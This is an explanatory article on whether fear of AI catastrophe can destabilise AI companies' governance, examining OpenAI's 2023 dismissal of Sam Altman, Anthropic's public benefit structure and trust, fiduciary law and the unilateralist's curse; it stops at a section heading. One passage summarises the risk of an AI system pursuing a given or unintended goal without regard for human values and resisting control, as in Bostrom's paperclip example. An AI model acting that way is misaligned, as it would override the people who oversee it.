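# Whether concern about existential risk from AI can destabilise the governance of companies that build AI

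## Who controls a company that builds AI

Most companies answer to their investors. A few that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do so only in part, because their founders feared that the technology could one day cause a catastrophe and gave certain directors or trustees the power to put humanity's safety ahead of profit. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, went furthest, because its directors had a duty to humanity but none to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, while a planned share sale valued the company at more than $80 billion. Altman was back five days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. People have argued ever since over whether fear of an AI catastrophe can destabilise a company, meaning cause sudden changes of control, mass departures or major commercial sacrifices that investors,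 staff and customers could not foresee.

### What a board does and whom it serves

A board of directors is a small group that has final authority over a company but does not run it from day to day. Directors set long-term plans and hire or fire the executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, a guide to corporate law that the state of Delaware publishes. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, are both incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a majority of the directors at a meeting with enough directors present can act for the whole board, unless the company's own rules require more. OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, so four of them could replace the chief executive.

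Directors hold this authority on behalf of others and have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the company or purpose they serve. Loyalty means putting the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own interests, and care means finding out the relevant facts before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

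The directors of an ordinary company aim for long-term value for stockholders. The Delaware judge Lori Will (2026) defends this narrow aim in *Back to Basics*. She argues that a board may consider employees, customers and the environment as "a means, but not an end", because a board that can justify any decision by pointing to somebody's interests "becomes accountable to no one". Such a board could excuse harm to its staff by citing a benefit to customers, and a judge would have no standard for finding fault. Will was not discussing AI companies, but her objection applies especially strongly to a director whose duty is to humanity, because almost any decision benefits some part of humanity.

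An ordinary board still has considerable room for caution. Its directors could hold back a dangerous product for years if they honestly believed that a disaster would ruin the company. But they could not knowingly sacrifice stockholders' money for a goal that would never pay them back.

Elections constrain directors more than the courts do. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and each share carries one vote unless the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director without giving a reason. But the certificate may give holders of a special class of shares the sole right to choose some directors, and founders have used this exception to shield boards from investors.

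### Power without a vote on the board

Investors in young technology companies rarely rely on the annual meeting for influence. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually require board seats in return for investing, and that they buy preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary ones. Preferred shares often also carry a right to veto major decisions. Together, a handful of these firms may hold most of the votes.

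People without votes can also put pressure on a board. AI companies need scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, and young companies are short of cash, so they pay for both partly with stakes in future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and business partners who have a large stake in a company's future profits and the power to hurt it by leaving. When an unhappy shareholder sells, the company carries on with a different shareholder, but it may not survive if several hundred researchers leave.

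Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it was OpenAI's most important partner of this kind. It had committed about $13 billion, much of it reportedly as credit for using its data centres. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

### Existential risk and the profit motive

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, and some people fear that advanced AI could bring this about. They argue that a system more capable than its makers would be difficult to control. Such a system might pursue the goal it was given with no regard for anything else that people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a machine that is instructed to maximise paperclip production and ends up converting much of the universe into paperclips. A system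 might also acquire goals that nobody intended. Researchers call the work of preventing both outcomes alignment. People disagree about how likely any of this is, but the concern can affect the control of a company if some of the people with power over it believe the risk is real.

Some founders thought that profit-seeking companies could not deal with existential risk from AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME in 2024 that markets handle many things very well but leave externalities, costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, said that a company gains commercially from every extra week in which it sells the best model, but that the longer its researchers can test the model before launch, the more confident they can be that launching it is safe.

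Competition weakens investors' incentive to be careful, even though they too would die in a catastrophe. A company that delays a launch bears the whole commercial cost of the delay, and a rival that goes ahead may create the same danger anyway. OpenAI's founders had this problem in mind early. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) quotes a 2017 interview in which Altman said, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole."

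Many people who hold these views have ties to effective altruism, a movement that began around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford. Its members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank existential risk from AI among the world's most urgent problems, and several of Anthropic's first trustees came from effective altruist circles.

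### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no owners who can take the surplus, and its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose, according to its certificate of incorporation, was to support AI research and produce technology that would benefit the public.

Donations had not raised enough money. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while protecting its mission. It therefore created a hybrid that it called a capped-profit company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their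 investment.

The cap did little to restrain ordinary commercial ambition. On Microsoft's $13 billion, a limit of 100 times comes to $1.3 trillion, so it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world. The stronger protection lay in who was in charge. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, trace the arrangement from the top down:

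- The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., had its own board of directors and no shareholders.
- The nonprofit was the sole owner of a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC.
- The management company ran OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership one partner, the general partner, makes the decisions, and the limited partners contribute in return for a share of the gains. Investors and employees were limited partners.
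- The management company also ran OpenAI LLC, the operating business into which Microsoft put its money.

One board thus controlled every entity, and no investor could elect or remove its directors. Microsoft's legal position was weaker than most people assumed. Aprill and her co-authors, like much of the press, described it as a 49 percent owner of the operating business. Rose Chan Loui later told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast, that OpenAI had corrected this on its website in December 2023, explaining that Microsoft had a right to a share of the profits but owned no part of the company.

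OpenAI's rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as decisions about payouts.

The OpenAI Charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, commits the company to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within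 two years. In 2019 the company added that it was willing to merge with such a project even if investors received nothing.

Investors could read these terms before they invested. Everyone who put money into the partnership or worked for it signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Besides the usual statement that the investment was risky, the operating company's agreement stated that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

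It is harder to settle how much of this was legally binding. The priority of the mission over profit was a term of contracts that investors had signed. The duty to humanity had a weaker legal basis. Aprill and her co-authors base the directors' legal duties on the nonprofit's charitable purposes, and Latsonas doubts that so broad a duty can constrain anyone. Members of the public could not enforce it, because in general only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of its directors' duties. Investors therefore knew that the board might one day sacrifice their money, but they could not tell when and had no vote to prevent it. Customers who built products on OpenAI's models had not signed the investors' agreements.

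### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic's founders chose a form closer to an ordinary company. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with shareholders and no cap on what they can earn. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit that the company names in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. OpenAI moved its business into a PBC in October 2025, with the nonprofit still in control, as its chair Bret Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*.

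OpenAI's earlier capped-profit agreements put the mission first, whereas PBC directors must balance several interests and need not put any of them first. Israel described the form to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate". Suppose a PBC's researchers ask for three more months to test a model while a competitor is about to launch. The directors may grant the request and lose sales, or refuse it and keep them. Either decision satisfies their duty as long as they are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not choose something no person of sound judgment would approve.

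The directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is meant to help, so those people cannot sue over the balance. Shareholders can, but only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, once the company has listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $80 billion, 2 percent means $1.6 billion of stock. After a listing, a moderately wealthy investor could qualify. Latsonas adds that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue as well. The company must report on its public benefit to its stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its own rules require it.

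In a public benefit corporation (PBC), the shareholders who can sue are also the people least likely to complain that the company made too much money and took too little care. Several legal scholars therefore doubt that this corporate form can hold directors to a mission. Some consider it nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that takes other people's interests into account. Delaware's courts have not yet defined the proper balance between those interests and the shareholders' own. Greg Curtis, who heads the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, itself a PBC, raised a worry with Latsonas similar to Will's, that directors with several competing aims can always cite one of them to avoid scrutiny.

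Shareholders of a public benefit corporation vote directors in and out under the same rules as shareholders of any other Delaware company, so directors who repeatedly chose safety over returns could lose their seats at the next annual meeting. Anthropic's founders dealt with this by adding the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members own no shares in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

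## The argument that fear of catastrophe unsettles a company, premise by premise

Critics of boards like OpenAI's see the boards' power to put safety ahead of profit as a danger to the companies. *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece published by The Daily Beast in the week of OpenAI's crisis, argued that the directors who dismissed Altman shared a belief that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI".

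The same reasoning would apply to any company with such directors. It has five premises:

1. Some directors or leaders of AI companies give great weight to the possibility of catastrophe.
2. With so much at stake, even a tiny cut in the probability of catastrophe outweighs any commercial loss.
3. Nobody else can check the directors' probabilities, so nobody can foresee what they will do.
4. The directors answer to no one.
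5. Staff and investors can retaliate, which turns a disputed decision into a crisis.

### What counts as destabilising a company

Destabilisation can take three forms:

- **Sudden change of control:** the people with authority over the company lose it within days, with no process that outsiders could have followed.
- **Mass departure:** so many employees leave, or credibly threaten to, that the company cannot carry on its work.
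- **Unforeseen commercial sacrifice:** the company gives up a product, a contract or a large amount of revenue for reasons that nobody could have anticipated from its published terms.

All three involve surprise. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023). Three days later he told an interviewer that "surprises are bad."

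A company can therefore lose heavily for the sake of safety without destabilising its governance, if it gave investors fair warning. OpenAI told its early investors to think of their money as a donation. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 with a public commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) adds that the company expected to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market and ask shareholders for patience.

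Investors who know of such a risk can pay less for their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against a public benefit might lead some investors to discount the stock. An investor who sees a 5 percent chance that the directors will one day give up half the company's value should pay 2.5 percent less for a share, and anyone who buys at that lower price gets something in return for the risk.

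A warning that covers every possible decision is honest, but it is of little use for planning. OpenAI's warning did not specify what would lead the board to sacrifice its investors' money. A hospital that builds software on an AI model needs to know which test results would lead the developer to withdraw the model, who would decide and how much notice the hospital would get.

A board does not destabilise its company just by saying no, either. Boards routinely turn down mergers, budgets and product launches. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) shows who can pause the release of a model. Sharma urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target, which is nearly the opposite of the critics' worry. If the people named in the filing paused a release for the reasons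 it gives, shareholders might lose a lot of money, but they could hardly claim to be surprised.

### Some leaders give catastrophe great weight

There is good evidence that leaders of AI companies take the risk of extinction seriously. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

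The list of signatories also makes it hard to blame OpenAI's crisis on belief alone. Altman signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who voted to dismiss him, and Mira Murati, whom the board chose as his interim replacement. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed too. So did the heads of two rival companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who still held his post when Anthropic went public three years later. People on every side of the dispute and at rival companies shared the belief, so it cannot explain why they fell out, or why one company had a crisis and another did not.

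Signing did not commit anyone to a probability of extinction or a policy. One signatory might have put the probability at one in a thousand and another at one in three. People who share the fear can draw opposite conclusions from it. The Daily Beast's writer acknowledged that Altman, who "harbors concerns about AI risk", had presided over the AI boom. Emmett Shear, whom OpenAI's board appointed to Altman's job after Murati, had said he wanted to cut the pace of AI development from ten to two.

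A narrower premise would therefore be easier to defend, namely that some directors think catastrophe fairly likely, think that slowing their own company would make it less likely, and have the votes to slow it. Whether OpenAI's directors fitted this description is disputed. The Daily Beast's writer claimed that all of them had links to effective altruism but gave none for Adam D'Angelo, one of the four who voted for the dismissal. Helen Toner, another of the four, later gave a different reason for the dismissal, saying in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that they could no longer believe what Altman told them.

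### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If a director values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, then humanity is worth $80 quadrillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a millionth of that, or $80 billion, which is about what OpenAI was worth in November 2023. On these figures, a director who believed that closing the company would cut the risk by two in a million should close it.

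In general, a sacrifice is worth making when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the cut in the probability of extinction, L is the value of everything that extinction would destroy and C is the commercial cost. Because L is so large, it hardly matters how valuable the company becomes. For a company worth $1 trillion, the break-even cut in risk is still only one in 80,000. Many people who worry about existential risk also count future generations. If there would be a hundred times as many people in the future as there are today, a cut of one in a hundred million would be enough to justify giving up the $80 billion company.

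Closing a company also affects what its rivals do. Let *a* be the fall in risk when a careful company stops work, and *b* the rise in risk when its researchers and customers move to a careless rival. The net cut in risk is *a* minus *b*, which can be negative. Suppose the closure removes three chances in a million of extinction but adds five. The director has destroyed an $80 billion company and made extinction more likely by two in a million, a further loss of $160 billion on the same valuation.

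A company that abandons a project out of caution risks helping a rival. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) predict that companies without directors who fear catastrophe will rush to take up any profitable project a careful company abandons, and that engineers may take the project to another employer or start a company to continue it. They also think a pause does less good once competitors have caught up, because the technology then arrives at about the same time. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a careful rival rests on similar reasoning.

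The arithmetic makes the company's commercial value nearly irrelevant, so the decision depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*. It does not by itself favour drastic action, because two directors with the same fear and the same valuation of human life could vote differently, one to close the company and the other to keep it in the lead.

It is also doubtful that people decide this way. Several signatories of the extinction statement run companies that went on releasing more powerful models. They may believe that withdrawing would make matters worse, or they may not trust such calculations at all. Some philosophers reject the method in extreme cases, because anyone who always multiplies probability by payoff would hand a wallet to a stranger who promised a large enough reward, however implausible the promise. They call this problem Pascal's mugging. To predict what a director will do, an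 investor needs to know the director's estimates and how far the director trusts them.

### Nobody can check the probabilities

One director might put the risk of extinction from a new model at one in a million, while a colleague puts it at one in ten thousand. On the valuation above, the first estimate would justify sacrificing up to $80 billion to avoid the risk, and the second up to $8 trillion. Releasing the model would not settle who was right, because on either estimate it would almost certainly not cause extinction.

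People in business make many judgments that nobody can check in advance, but a bad bet on a new product shows up in sales within a year or two, and the person who made it learns something or loses the job. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether a director's caution prevented one or was unnecessary. A director who worries too much therefore never discovers the mistake, while one who worries too little would discover it only after a catastrophe, too late to prevent it.

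Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that there is little data on rare disasters, so people have to rely on models, and different models lead them to very different views of what to do. He gives future AI as an example that combines rare catastrophe with a new technology and weak regulation. Judging public benefit in general poses a milder form of the same difficulty. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an account of the company's plans to go public, quotes experts who say that its governance leaves wide leeway over how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

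People outside the company may still be able to foresee what the directors will do if the company ties its decisions to things they can observe. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular dangers in a model require before the company trains it further or releases it. An investor who cannot judge whether a dangerous test result makes a disaster more likely can still read the framework, follow the results and estimate how close the next model is to the limit, so the directors' private estimates of that risk matter much less.

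The company can rewrite such rules, and they cover models but not personnel. OpenAI's customers could not have learned from any framework in October 2023 that the chief executive was about to lose his job. The premise is therefore strongest for decisions that depend on directors' judgment of a person or of the company's whole direction, and weakest for decisions about particular products.

### The unilateralist's curse

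Unchecked estimates cause more trouble when several people can each act on their own. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone, the group will take harmful steps too often, even if every member wants only the common good. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

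In the paper's model, each member of the group estimates the value of an action, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and let *p* be the probability that any one member mistakenly judges it to be good. If the *N* members err independently of one another, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five people each independently misjudge 10 percent of the time, all five judge correctly 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). In the other 41 percent of cases somebody acts wrongly, even though nobody is biased or selfish. The decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate, and the more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

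Voting almost removes the problem. If three of the five must agree before anything happens, the group acts wrongly only when at least three of them make the same mistake, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. On paper, OpenAI's board was even better protected, because four of its six members had to agree. With the same 10 percent error rate, it would act wrongly about once in 800 decisions.

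But the formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Directors who read the same papers, attend the same conferences and take advice from the same friends are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the five still errs 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a source that misleads all of them. A majority vote then fails about 5 percent of the time, roughly six times as often as before. If all their errors came from a shared source, the vote would fail 10 percent of the time, as often as a single director would.

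Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman, Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat together on the board of a research centre for AI governance, according to a writer in The Daily Beast. They may therefore have shared some errors, though people in the same circle can also catch one another's mistakes. An investor judging how well a board's votes protect the company should ask where its directors get their information, as well as how many directors there are.

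The same mathematics applies to the power to block. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can veto a resolution. In such a group the most pessimistic member decides, and good proposals fail too often. A company that gave each of several safety officials a veto over every release would hold back safe models because of the number of vetoes, even if none of the officials held extreme views.

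Rival companies, however, are in the same position as the magazine. If five companies can each build a dangerous system and each misjudges the danger 10 percent of the time, the probability that at least one releases its system is again 41 percent. A cautious board helps here, but if only one of the five companies cuts its error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, the probability falls only to 35 percent. That supports Fried and Reiter's view that careful directors at one or two companies bring society little benefit when the rest of the industry has no such directors.

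Bostrom and colleagues propose countering the curse with a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They can share their evidence first. If that is impossible, each can imagine being the only one in favour and ask what the others may have seen. In the paper's calculation, the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but each member of a group of four should hold back unless the estimate is at least one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above zero.

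Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but doubts that it often matters in practice, because societies have built institutions to deal with over-optimistic individuals. A chemist who proposes a doubtful drug can rely on years of trials to weed it out. He thinks the curse does the most damage where no such institutions exist, and he includes future AI among those cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, defending people who act without society's consent. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle. Dissenters have sometimes been right, and a board that always waited for agreement would rarely stop anything.

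### The directors answer to no one

Fried and Reiter use the term mission guardians for directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the company's mission above investors' returns. They call these guardians "agents without principals". An agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, as a lawyer acts for a client. Humanity cannot instruct, question or replace mission guardians the way a client can instruct, question or replace a lawyer.

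Taken literally, the premise is false. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), Delaware applies largely the same corporate law to nonprofits as to businesses, and its courts judge nonprofit directors' duties by standards from business cases. OpenAI's directors therefore did have legal duties in 2023, but they owed them to the nonprofit's purpose rather than to investors, and attorneys general rarely sue over such duties.

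Fried and Reiter use "accountability" more narrowly, to mean that investors can replace the directors. OpenAI's board was unaccountable in that sense. Fried and Reiter add that a company cannot easily use pay as a substitute. It can reward an ordinary chief executive with shares, but the benefit of humanity has no market price on which to base a bonus. A guardian who does not risk dismissal and is not paid for results is guided only by conscience, reputation and the opinion of colleagues.

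Independence from investors can also make a company more stable. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run it, their duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed things besides the price. Guardians may therefore be able to prevent a sudden change of control, which is one of the three forms of destabilisation, when ordinary directors would have to allow it.

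### Staff and investors can retaliate

A controversial board decision becomes a crisis if other people can punish the board for it. After OpenAI's board replaced one executive, Altman, 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and he came back. Within five days of the decision, the company faced a second change of control.

The power to retaliate can also prevent a crisis, because directors who expect a walkout will hesitate to provoke one. Most confrontations of this kind probably never happen. An open crisis occurs only when directors misjudge the response or decide to accept it. OpenAI's directors had little opportunity to learn how strong the response would be, because they gave Microsoft and the staff no chance to react before they acted.

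Investors and employees cannot easily deter a guardian by threatening financial ruin, since the guardian may think it worth accepting. Threatening to continue the work elsewhere is much more effective. If 700 researchers and engineers move to Microsoft and build the same systems there, the guardian has given up the company without slowing the technology. In the earlier calculation, retaliation raises *b*, the risk that the decision adds elsewhere, so directors should include retaliation when they estimate *b*.

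This makes the last premise a problem for critics who argue that fear of catastrophe makes directors reckless. A director who cares only about the probability of extinction has a strong reason to avoid a fight that would scatter the company's researchers among its rivals. Carelessness about the consequences, overconfidence or inexperience would explain such a fight at least as well as fear of catastrophe does.

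### Too little, too much and double trouble

Most scholars who have studied mission guardians expect them to be weak and to give way gradually, because the company needs capital, its partners and founders have their own interests, and employees hold shares. The Harvard Law Review calls this amoral drift. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They test for this by asking whether the guardians harmed or endangered the investors, and whether the guardians defeated their own mission as they themselves understood it. They call the combination "double trouble".

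The second question matters because losses to investors prove very little alone. Fried and Reiter accept that if guardians cost investors money and advanced the mission, one could say that the arrangement worked as intended. Putting the two questions together gives four possible results:

| Investors | Mission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | Advanced | Both sides gain |
| Harmed or endangered | Advanced | The arrangement does what its founders designed it to do |
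| No serious harm | Defeated | The guardians did too little |
| Harmed or endangered | Defeated | Double trouble |

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with a sharp conflict between investors and guardians built into them from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They find double trouble at OpenAI and at Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors tried to end sales in some territories and left the local seller with permanent rights. At both companies the guardians were fully insulated, meaning investors could not remove them. At Anthropic a large majority of shareholders can strip the guardians of their power, and Fried and Reiter credit this kill switch with making a crisis much less likely. They also acknowledge that guardians who fear dismissal are more likely to do too little.

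The verdict on Ben & Jerry's is easier to defend than the verdict on OpenAI. OpenAI's investors were in danger for five days but kept their stakes, and by November 2026 Boston 25 News was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as worth potentially trillions of dollars. The test treats danger and actual loss alike. On the mission, Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe", because Altman stayed while most of the directors and several researchers with a reputation for caution left. Confirming that would require knowing how the company would have behaved if the board had never acted.

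Two failures out of three companies is also a very small sample, as Fried and Reiter stress. It is enough to show that guardians can do too much, but not how often they will. Ben & Jerry's arrangement had lasted about twenty years without an open conflict. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors' real motives may have had nothing to do with the mission, and that they do not know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

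The theory attributes the trouble to a lack of accountability and incentives, so it does not depend on fear of extinction. Ben & Jerry's directors, for example, were concerned with a territorial conflict. If the theory is right, directors with any strong moral purpose could cause the same kind of crisis. Fear of catastrophe adds to the problem because the stakes are so high that no commercial loss looks decisive, and because events will almost never correct the directors' estimate of the risk.

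### The founders wanted a board that could stop the company

Defenders of OpenAI's board answer the whole argument by saying that the founders deliberately gave the board the power to halt or even ruin the company, so fearful directors were not exploiting a flaw. Fortune (2023) explained during the crisis that Altman himself had set up the structure to protect the company from the influence of capital markets. He had also said in the spring of 2023 that the board could fire him. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, he recalled that remark and said, "The board did that," according to Fortune (2024).

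On this view, a board that never used the power would be failing in its duty. The ethicist Ann Skeet argued in Fortune (2023) that the directors were obliged to ensure the company fulfilled its mission, even if that meant moving slowly and disappointing investors. She thought some investors might even want a cautious company. By this reasoning, it would be as wrong to call such a board destabilising as to blame an auditor for refusing to sign the accounts. Investors and employees had also accepted the mission's priority in writing.

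This reply succeeds against the claim that guardians have no business overruling investors, but it does not excuse how they do it. The blogger Zvi concludes in *OpenAI #12* that either the board had a duty to dismiss Altman or its members were lying about what had happened, yet he still calls the execution botched, especially the failure to explain the decision. Although everyone had notice that the directors could remove the chief executive, nobody outside the boardroom knew they would do it on a Friday in November, with no permanent successor and no account of the evidence.

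The founders wanted a board that could stop dangerous research, but their intentions also leave open whether that power works. OpenAI's directors discovered that the research could move to Microsoft with the staff, so a board can have full authority to stop its company and still be unable to stop the work.

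## Why OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's crisis is the best-known apparent example of directors' fear of an AI catastrophe unsettling a company, but whether it is one depends on why four directors voted to dismiss Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have since answered questions about the vote under oath, mostly because of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded a rival, xAI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

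There are four explanations for the dismissal. The directors may have feared what OpenAI was building, or they may have stopped believing what Altman told them. They may have acted because of old quarrels and a contest for control of the board. Or a small, inexperienced board may have turned a manageable dispute into a crisis. More than one of these can be true, but the critics' argument holds only if fear of catastrophe contributed to the decision.

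### Six directors and four votes

According to Fan and Nguyen, OpenAI's directors in November 2023 were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. The first three worked for OpenAI, and Brockman chaired the board. The other three were outsiders with no shares in the company. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, and Toner worked at a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology.

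Altman and Brockman would not vote for their own removal, so the dismissal needed the votes of all four other directors, and a motive that only two of them held cannot explain it. Toner and McCauley had the closest ties to people who worry about existential risk. In a pretrial deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds many effective altruist projects. The lawyer also brought up Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to run the foundation and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Such ties might make a director quicker to see danger in OpenAI or merit in Anthropic, but D'Angelo and Sutskever had no comparable ties.

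Sutskever also had $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares at stake when he voted, according to Heath (2026) in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing them. Even if he did worry, greed is a poor explanation for his vote.

### From private complaints to a dismissal

The earliest dated evidence is a document that Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote on 30 September 2022. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes it as a list of complaints that Murati apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was producing chaos, that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how it reached that goal.

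Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling its board. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to directors knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until early 2023, testified that every director had been extremely concerned. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* reports that Altman appears to accept that the board had no warning. His defenders reply that nobody could have known the launch was worth reporting, because OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview and developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022.

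Sutskever told the court that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition he said he had not planned it, because it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons, and the board shrank to six.

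In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and then to D'Angelo and McCauley. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

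All four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on 16 November. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that he was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors' work. Brockman lost his position as chair but was supposed to keep his job at the company. Murati became interim chief executive, and the directors expected a seamless transition. They cited OpenAI's mission and Charter but did not mention a dangerous model or a disagreement about the pace of research.

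### Distrust of Altman

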